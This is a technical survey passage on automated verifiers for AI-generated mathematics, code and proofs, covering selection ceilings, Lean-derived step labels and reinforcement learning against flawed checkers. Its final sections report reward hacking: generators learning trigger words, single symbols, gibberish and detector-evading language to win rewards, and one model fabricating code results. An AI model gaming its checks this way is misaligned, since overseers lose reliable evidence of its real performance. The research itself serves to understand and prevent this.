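Comparing candidates is easier than judging them individually, especially when, as in *Aletheia*, the prompt guarantees that exactly one is correct. A verifier might accept a polished wrong program on its own and still prefer the correct one beside it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives evidence that this difference matters. It uses the scores of 19 reward models on mathematics solutions by two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With one fixed threshold for acceptance, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. With a separate threshold for each generator, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which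 is what chance would give.

So these reward models gave the stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. This shift makes a fixed threshold unreliable but doesn't affect comparisons between two solutions by the same generator. It could explain part of the drop that Zhou and colleagues saw, but they recorded only yes-or-no verdicts, which have no threshold to adjust.

Training may not explain why *Aletheia*, which trained its verifiers, got different results from Zhou and colleagues, who did not. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models in three ways to compare pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong according to the answer key. The generators in the training data solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges still lost accuracy on solutions from stronger generators, which solved 42% to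 50%. Retraining on the stronger generators' solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, with little loss of accuracy on the older solutions.

Training and comparison together are therefore not enough. The training method may still matter, because Singh and colleagues used imitation and DPO on stored assessments, without generating new ones during training. In *Aletheia*, the 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with DPO lost 8.2 points on stronger generators, compared with 4.4 for the full method. At 7 billion parameters, though, the losses were similar, at 8.2 points with DPO and 7.5 with the full method, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

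Nearly all of the judges in the *Shelf Life* experiments also did worse on new questions than on new solutions to questions from their training data. Part of what they learned was presumably the answers to those questions. *Aletheia* tests its verifiers only on new problems, so its baseline already includes this drop.

The subject matter seems less likely to explain the conflict. Stronger models' mistakes don't appear easy to spot in code, since test suites miss them more often than weaker models' mistakes. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

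### A ceiling on selection

Error rates like these limit how much a verifier can improve a generator's results, however many solutions the generator writes. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions to a problem that are correct. The verifier accepts a share t of the correct solutions and a share f of the wrong ones. Out of all solutions, it accepts tp that are correct and f(1 − p) that are wrong, so the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

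tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) = ps / (ps + 1 − p), where s = t/f.

Only the ratio s matters, not t or f separately. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones has s = 9, and so does one that accepts 9% and 1%.

| Share of solutions that are correct (p) | s = 9 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |

The first column repeats the earlier example with 100 solutions. The formula is easier to use with odds. At p = 0.2, the odds that a solution is correct are 1 to 4. The verifier's acceptance multiplies those odds by s, which is 9 here, giving 9 to 4, or about 69%. At p = 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the verifier would need an s of about 43 to reach the same 69%. s also tends to be lower on hard problems, because verifiers reject more of the correct solutions.

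Sampling more solutions helps only up to this ceiling. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted solutions and fails if there are none. Iyengar shows that its chance of success with N solutions is

ceiling × [1 − (1 − q)^N],

where q is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, q is 0.26. The chance of success is 18% with one solution, 48% with four and 69% with 16, and it never goes higher. Yet with 16 solutions there is a 97% chance that at least one is correct.

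With a single solution, the verifier in this example lowers the success rate, which would be 20% without any check. Iyengar found the same effect in software repair data. When a coding agent made one attempt per issue, discarding patches that a verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The formula also shows why a verifier may do little for a strong generator. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate is 32% for the weaker generator and 83% for the stronger one. Even if it accepts every correct solution, s is 3.1 for the weaker generator and only 1.2 for the stronger. If the weaker generator solves 20% of problems and the stronger 60% (invented figures), filtering raises these rates to at most 44% and 64%. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect with GPT-4o as the filter. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering cut the gap between two Gemma models,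 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, from 10.3 points to 2.5.

A weak generator can still fail to match a stronger one, even when a verifier filters its attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests to filter programs and the extended tests to check whether those that passed were correct. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap.

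Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models produce more false positives, which seems to contradict Iyengar's finding on the same benchmark. The two findings can both be true because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks, a strong one solves 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Using Iyengar's rates, the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

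Stroebl and colleagues also studied the case where delivering a wrong program is penalized. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The tasks still unsolved after ten attempts are mostly ones where p is low, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive.

Taking a majority vote among several judges raises the ceiling only if it raises s. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. On MATH500, it accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct ones, and the ceiling did not change. A third of the wrong MATH500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra votes mostly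 repeated the same mistake.

### The highest scores decide the limit

A verifier that gives scores has a different s at every threshold, so a developer can try to get past the ceiling by setting a stricter one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out when this succeeds. They use the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted (the false positive rate) as the threshold changes. A very strict threshold accepts almost nothing, so it falls near the start of the curve, where the false positive rate is close to zero.

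They prove that, for a single problem, the shape of the curve near that point determines the accuracy that unlimited sampling can reach. If some threshold accepts a few correct solutions and no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%. Otherwise, if the curve starts at zero, the limit is the formula above with s replaced by the curve's slope at its start. That slope is the share of correct solutions accepted divided by the share of wrong solutions accepted when the threshold accepts only the very highest scores. The limit is the same for best-of-n selection and rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above the threshold.

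Three hypothetical verifiers show how much this can matter. Verifier A gives a high score to 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest. B gives a high score to 80% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. C is the same as B, except that one wrong solution in 1,000 gets a higher score than anything else. Ties are broken at random, and 20% of the generator's solutions are correct.

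| Verifier | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| B | 33% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 33% | 93% | 45% | 0% |

A, B and C have about the same accuracy when choosing between two candidates. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-2 accuracy depends only on p and the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. This area is about 0.90 for all three.

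They also prove that, whatever accuracy a developer measures with few samples, some verifiers would produce almost exactly the same results and then reach 0% or 100% with more samples. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold loosens, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, but developers still can't tell from the early results how far it will rise. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates must therefore come from problems whose curves are not concave, like C's.

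The theory closely predicted the accuracies that Dorner and colleagues measured on individual GSM8K problems, using 1,000 sampled solutions for each. On one problem, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three candidates but diverged with more. On the full GSM8K test set, two Qwen3 verifiers, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, also performed equally well with few samples but clearly differently with more. For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling did better than best-of-n selection, though the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew.

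These results limit what a developer can conclude from *Aletheia*'s scores. Its task of picking one program from two to five is close to the "best of 2" column, so a verifier that scores 88% on it could behave like A, B or C when choosing among hundreds of programs. Measuring the difference directly takes many wrong solutions. A verifier with s = 99 that accepts half of the correct solutions accepts about one wrong solution in 200, so it would make only about five of the mistakes that set its ceiling in a test with 1,000 wrong solutions. The ceiling holds only while the generator stays the same, since training a generator against the verifier can change both p and s.

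## Can a formal proof checker train a judge of ordinary written proofs?

An answer key can't grade a proof that 2t is at most t² + 1 for every real number t, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument can be right or wrong. The formal proof checker Lean is far more reliable than a language model at checking arguments, but it accepts only proofs written in its own language. A developer has to translate an ordinary proof before Lean can label it, and translation tends to remove the mistakes that the label should record.

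In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested whether models translate written proofs faithfully by making small changes to the proofs and having seven models translate them into Lean. For example, a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 might now have 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and Lean would reject it. Most of the models restored the original. Among translations that clearly followed either version, five of the models kept the changed number or symbol in only 6.3% on average, while two systems built for translating proofs kept it in 41.8% and 26.1%. When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step, the models usually supplied a new one. Lean may then approve a proof that differs from the written one.

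Translation can also make good proofs fail. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean, and points out that Lean requires much smaller steps than people usually write. If the translation doesn't fill in the missing steps, Lean will reject a proof that a teacher would accept.

One response is to use Lean only as evidence. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) splits a proof into small inferences, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and ignores any translation whose meaning has drifted from the original. If Lean can't prove a claim in time, *FaithSieve* treats the result as inconclusive. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) does the same when it uses Lean to reward a generator's most common answer. On 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 found the first error, or correctly reported none, 81.4% of the time with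 *FaithSieve* and 72.3% of the time by just reading the proof. With a looser test for drifted meaning, the figure fell to 70.9%, so the evidence from Lean no longer helped.

That system needs Lean and many model calls for every proof it judges, whereas a trained verifier would need Lean only to label its training data.

### Writing every step twice

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have one model write the ordinary and Lean versions of a proof together, rather than translate a finished proof. The model puts each sentence of ordinary mathematics beside the line of Lean that carries it out. The researchers started from about 17,800 theorems in public formal collections and used Claude Sonnet 5 for most of the proofs.

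The model writes the whole proof in one pass, without seeing Lean's output. If it saw the output, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the verifier needs those mistakes as examples. The instructions always ask for a real proof, but many of the theorems are hard enough that genuine attempts fail.

One theorem is that for every exponent k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n > N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. A shortened version of the model's attempt follows.

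| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a bound N. | Correct |
| 2. Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | Correct |
| 3. It remains to show that 1 is larger than N and that 1 divides the sum. | Correct |
| 4. 1 is larger than N. | Incorrect |
| 5. The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1. | Incorrect |

Lean rejects the fourth line, since N could be any number. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect". Step 5 is true, but it gets "incorrect" because it follows a failed step. If a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, its last step gets "incorrect".

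A line of Lean can also fail when the mathematics is fine. In one attempt, the model used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but cited it in a form that its version of Lean's library doesn't accept. A second model therefore reads Lean's error message and decides whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the code. It can try once to fix a syntax error without changing the argument, and Lean then checks the proof again. The second model also discards attempts in which the prose and the Lean code disagree.

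The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) and 152,005 step labels, with no human annotation. The verifier trains only on the sentences and their labels, without any Lean code.

### How good are these labels?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the labels by having another model, Claude Opus 5, read 99 proofs without seeing how they had been labelled. The proofs came from the pool as it stood before the last round of filtering. Of the 52 that the pipeline had labelled correct, Claude judged one incorrect. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found no error in 20.

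In a second audit, Opus 5 checked individual steps that the pipeline had flagged as the first error, 30 from each of six classes. Four classes concern the Lean code, such as citing a library theorem wrongly. Opus 5 judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps in each of these sound, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof in those classes. The other two, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, were the largest classes of mathematical error. Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps in each sound, but the researchers kept both classes in the dataset. They think that most of the steps Opus 5 judged sound really are correct, and that the second model mistook an error in the code for an error in the mathematics.

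In total, 26 of the 60 steps (43%) were sound, though with so few steps the true share could easily be anywhere from 31% to 56%. If 43% held for all the mathematical classes, about 1,800 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs would have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step. Some of those proofs will still contain a real error later, and Opus 5 may have missed some errors. Even so, the "incorrect" labels are much less reliable than the "correct" ones.

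These mistakes are unlikely to be random. Some kinds of mathematics are harder to write in Lean than others, and a verifier can partly detect which from the prose. It may therefore learn to reject sound steps that are hard to formalise, just as a verifier can learn to reject correct answers that contain a full stop if the answer checker marks them wrong.

### Rewarding the right steps

The verifier writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it using GRPO with the reward

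r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a proof with an error, R = C × I. Here C is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels "correct", and I is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels "incorrect". For a proof with no error, R is 1 if the verifier labels every step "correct" and 0 otherwise.

The paper's example is a proof with six steps, the last two of which are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 finds half of the incorrect steps and gets the verdict right, so it earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to other responses.

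| Steps the verifier flags | C | I | R | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Because the formula multiplies C by I, the verifier can't earn the step reward here by giving every step the same label. Flagging one step too early reduces the reward less than flagging one step too late, both in this proof and in any other where most of the steps come before the error.

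### Lean's labels against human labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 500 updates each. They trained one on their own data and the other on PRM800K, a published set of 800,000 human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the best score among four much larger commercial models, which received the same instructions but no special training.

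| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on difficult open-ended mathematics | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| ProcessBench: F1 for finding the first error | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| PRMBench: accuracy at finding the first error | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
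| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on olympiad proofs | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 85.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The untrained model scored lower, at 37.1%, probably because responses in the wrong format count as errors. Part of its gain from training may therefore come from learning the format.

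The first row is the weakest evidence. LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs come from the same pipeline, so a verifier can score higher on it by learning to repeat the pipeline's labelling errors. The other four benchmarks come from outside the pipeline, and the LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K verifier on three of them, by 4.1 to 9.7 points.

On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on the proof checker's labels scored 8.1 points below the one trained on human labels, and barely better than with no training. ProcessBench contains short solutions much like those in PRM800K, which favours the human labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of the gap to different labelling rules. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid, so their verifier would sometimes flag a step too early. Consistent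 with this explanation, the number of flags before the true error rose from 158 to 379 during a longer training run. But the rise fits the audit equally well, since a verifier trained on sound steps labelled "incorrect" would also flag too early.

The gain in choosing proofs was small. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. When the LeanPRM verifier chose among 16 proofs for the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice. Its balanced accuracy of 66.4% suggests a larger gain, because with 30% of all the proofs correct, at least 39% of the proofs it accepts must be correct. The two results probably differ because correct proofs cluster on the easier problems. A verifier can score well overall by accepting more proofs for easy problems, but this doesn't help it choose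 between two proofs for the same problem.

A larger verifier, with 8 billion parameters, gained 29 points on LeanPRM-Bench, but that only brought it up to the smaller verifier's score, and its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench barely changed.

### Is it the labels or the proofs?

The LeanPRM verifier differs from the one trained on PRM800K both in having labels from Lean and in training on proofs rather than solutions to problems with a final answer. Training on proofs may be enough to explain its gains on proof benchmarks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which would separate the effect of the proofs from that of the labels. The audit judged many of the flagged steps sound, so it would not be surprising if the proofs mattered more.

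The researchers did rule out one other explanation, that the model judged proofs better because it had become better at solving problems. A copy of the model that was rewarded for solving problems correctly got much better at solving them but no better at judging proofs.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that labels from formal tools can teach a verifier something by themselves. Its method, FoVer, trains verifiers on formal solutions that contain almost no ordinary prose. For logic problems, Z3 supplies the labels. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A, and the task is to show C. A solution correctly derives B from A and "A implies B", but then derives C from B and "A implies B", which is the wrong premise. Z3 looks for a case in which B and "A implies B" are true but C is false,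 and finds one. The step is therefore labeled "incorrect", even though C does follow from the original premises and a checker that compared only the conclusion would have approved the solution.

Kamoi and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, to check formal proofs of answers to grade school math word problems. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so to label each step, they replaced the justification of every other step with "sorry", a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. A valid step after a mistake can therefore be labeled correct, unlike in LeanPRM.

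Labelling single steps also makes mistranslated problems matter less. In one training example, a small model translated a word problem so badly that a man's age came out above 2,000. The label is still right, because it records only that 2010 − 2022 + 2005 isn't 83.

Two models were trained on 40,000 labelled steps and tested on ordinary written solutions. The ProcessBench row gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. The other rows give the share of questions answered correctly when the verifier chose among seven solutions.

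| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | Qwen 2.5 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong steps (ProcessBench) | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Scheduling, tracking and sorting puzzles | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
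| Academic questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Both models got much better at finding wrong steps in written mathematics, and this can't be because they had read more of it. The gains in choosing solutions were small, and they were uneven on subjects far from the training data. Strict labels also seem to have made the trained Llama model too strict for ordinary work. Kamoi and colleagues noticed that it gave a score of only 0.68 to a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, while the untrained model gave the step 1.00.

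But FoVer doesn't settle the question about LeanPRM. It compares each trained verifier with an untrained one, so some of the gain may come from practice at labelling steps of any kind. Its written tests also use problems with short answers rather than open-ended proofs.

### A prover's own mistakes

A judge can learn only from the mistakes in its training data, and in LeanPRM these all come from Claude models. The verifier's gains on outside benchmarks suggest that what it learned carries over to other proofs, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say Claude's mistakes may be less varied than those a judge needs to catch. The theorems are also mostly algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems, with only some calculus and combinatorics.

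The proofs don't read quite like human ones either. Each sentence has to match a line of Lean, so one proof about a set of 1,985 numbers opens with a statement that it uses classical logic. That matters in Lean, but few mathematicians would write it. These proofs also spell out steps that people skip.

Some of the mistakes are too easy to spot. In the attempt to prove the theorem about divisors with n = 1, step 4 ends with the phrase "the weak point of this attempted construction", which refers to the step itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs whose failing step uses words such as "unjustified" or "false", but this sentence contains none of them. A verifier could flag the step from that phrase alone, without checking any mathematics.

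They expect the method to improve as provers do, since stronger provers write longer and harder proofs. That seems right for the correct examples. But a stronger prover also fails less often, so the pipeline would need more or harder theorems to collect the same number of mistakes. Those mistakes would probably be subtler, which would make them more useful for training but harder for the second model to tell apart from failures of the code.

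### Why predict what Lean will say?

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers that read Lean code, not prose, and predict whether Lean will accept it. Lean could check the same code exactly, so such a verifier is worthwhile only if it is faster than Lean.

The training set has 4.84 million programs labelled by Lean, of which 44.8% are valid. One model reads a program and outputs "true" or "false". A second copies out the program and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce, and any predicted error counts as a rejection. The combined verifier accepts a program only if both models do. On 68,932 programs from three other provers, it predicted Lean's verdict with 87.8% accuracy, while rejecting everything would have scored 59.2%. It accepted 97.4% of the valid programs, which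 implies it accepted about 19% of the invalid ones.

Milikic and colleagues used the verifier to help train a prover. Each training step produces 1,024 candidate proofs. With 64 checks running in parallel and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, Lean takes about 420 seconds to check them all, partly because a few slow proofs delay the rest. The verifier takes about 90 seconds. In the hybrid method, both start together. When the verifier finishes, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned, which cover about 43% of the proofs, and uses the verifier's predictions for the rest. This shortens a training step by about 31%, from 1,050 to 720 seconds.

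The table shows the share of 488 problems that the prover solved after training. Lean checked all of these final proofs.

| Source of reward | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 |
| Hybrid of Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 |
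| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | Not reported |

Giving Lean a 13-second limit saves as much time as the hybrid method but results in a worse prover. A correct proof that runs out of time counts as a failure, so an exact checker with a time limit produces false negatives. Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 proofs that had exceeded the 60-second limit, allowing ten minutes each. Of the 797 that got a verdict, 58.1% were valid, and the verifier had accepted 80.1% of the valid ones. The verifier is sometimes wrong, but for slow proofs its predictions are better than assuming failure. Predictions alone did worse than the hybrid method, so Lean's verdicts still mattered.

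Training the verifier's two models took about 728 GPU-hours, and each hybrid run saves about 130, so it takes about six runs to recover the compute used in training. Others can skip this training because Milikic and colleagues have released the models. The team expects laboratories with many more processors for running Lean to gain less.

The verifier also became less accurate as the prover changed. Its false positive rate on the prover's new attempts rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. When Milikic and colleagues used a much smaller classifier instead, it ended up accepting 99.6% of invalid proofs. After one pass through the training problems, the prover trained with that classifier solved 48.4% of the test problems with one attempt, fewer than before training.

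## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an imperfect verifier?

Reinforcement learning pushes a generator towards outputs its verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct, so the errors of a verifier like Milikic and colleagues' small classifier can grow during training.

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to Beth's cookie problem, two correct and six wrong. The table compares the solutions' GRPO advantages when the verifier makes no mistakes and when it also accepts one wrong solution.

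| Solution | Advantage with perfect verdicts | Advantage with one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct solutions | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong solution that the verifier accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other five wrong solutions | −0.58 | −0.77 |

When the verifier accepts a wrong solution, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as the correct solutions in the group, and reinforces the correct ones less than it would have if the mistake had been rejected. The effect is worse on hard problems. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier produces no update, but a single false positive gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

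One such update does little harm. The damage depends on whether the mistakes accepted in later groups share something that the generator can learn.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. Random false positives reinforce a different mistake each time, so their effects mostly cancel. Correct solutions still get a higher average reward as long as the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, the same condition that applied to training a verifier on noisy labels.

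Some generators can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts that this much error would at worst slow learning.

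Systematic errors depend on the problem or on how the solution is written, and the generator can't exploit some of them. A wrong answer key rewards one wrong answer to one problem, which doesn't help with the next problem. The thin MBPP tests that Zhang studied accepted many wrong programs, but training didn't make those programs more common. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted any answer within a certain length range. The generator had trouble producing answers of that length, so in most runs the false positive rate stayed below 30% and the errors only slowed learning.

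An exploitable error is a false positive that the generator can learn to trigger, such as with a phrase or a format. The false positive rate then rises during training, sometimes from almost zero to almost 100%. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the generator gets no better at the task, or gets worse.

### Which errors stall or destroy learning?

Egashira and colleagues compared these errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker for this task is trivial to write, so they could add one error at a time and still know the true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt after training.

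| Error added to the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 21% | 16% |
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69% | 54% |
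| Accepts anything containing a stock opening word | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing a word associated with computer code | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That fits the Qwen results, but OLMo was still about 13 points behind after training with random rejections, and the experiment doesn't show that more training steps would have closed the gap.

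Learning stalled when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50 the false positive rate was close to 100%, so nearly every answer got the same reward and GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. The stalled runs also gained less than the table suggests, because Qwen solved 53% of the problems without any training when sampled with less randomness.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the generator learned a style of answer along with each word. After the stock opening word, it usually solved the problem correctly. After the other word, it wrote code that it could not run and then made up a result.

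Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage of outputs containing the trigger when an exact checker gives the rewards. In the group of eight solutions above, suppose three contain a certain phrase and one of those three is correct. The phrase's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19, which is positive because solutions containing the phrase are correct more often than the group as a whole.

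They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Four of these runs show how conditional advantage and frequency combine.

| Type of phrase | Share of outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an addition step | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Describes an addition step | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
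| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one was rewarded often enough to take over. It ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions. The rarer phrase disappeared before it could spread, so it had no effect. The useful phrases spread in both runs and stopped progress, because once every output contains the trigger, the reward no longer depends on the answer.

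A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make a checker safer. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, the checker made fewer errors at the start, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that rewarding errors in one direction taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

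These errors were all artificial and the task was simple. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern, but the worst trigger word didn't affect an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never produced the word during training. The harm a checker's flaw causes can therefore depend on which generator is being trained.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody deliberately damaged. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the *Pitfalls* paper, compares rule-based checkers with language models that check a final answer against the answer key.

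The 14% false negative rate quoted earlier comes from the simplest of three rule-based checkers, while the other two rejected about 7% and 8% of correct answers. The rates were 12% to 22% on a harder set of problems and 42% to 65% on general science questions. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger generators.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid like TinyV, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. The hybrid worked well with a 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier that had no special training. They then fine-tuned this verifier on about 20,000 written judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, so its labels came from a language model instead of a program. Among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share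 of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

The more accurate verifier gave worse results in training. The table shows the best average score that a 7-billion-parameter generator reached on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average before training was 41.0%.

| Second stage after the rule-based checker | Best average |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Generative verifier, not fine-tuned | 57.3% |
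| The same verifier, fine-tuned | 55.6% |
| A different fine-tuned generative verifier | 57.0% |

When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against their own fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's independent assessment of the same outputs fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce two kinds of answer that the verifier accepted: a single meaningless symbol and long stretches of gibberish. The same verifier failed after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and after about 200 on science questions. The generator trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

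A discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters did not fail. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the generator trained with it scored 21.7% on a 2024 competition exam, compared with 20.4% for the best run in the table. Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly with several types of meaningless or manipulative answers. Depending on the type, these attacks succeeded 11% to 35% of the time against their fine-tuned verifier, but at most 1.1% of the time against two discriminative verifiers in the main results. The researchers suggest that a generative verifier is easier to mislead because an answer can influence the reasoning the verifier writes before its verdict.

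Their advice to prefer discriminative verifiers seems reasonable, but it goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The discriminative verifier in the training run was also twice as large and had different training data. The other fine-tuned generative verifier in the table improved the generator, and on the second dataset it did so without being exploited. Discriminative verifiers are not safe in general either, since the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues broke were also discriminative, though they were not given an answer key.

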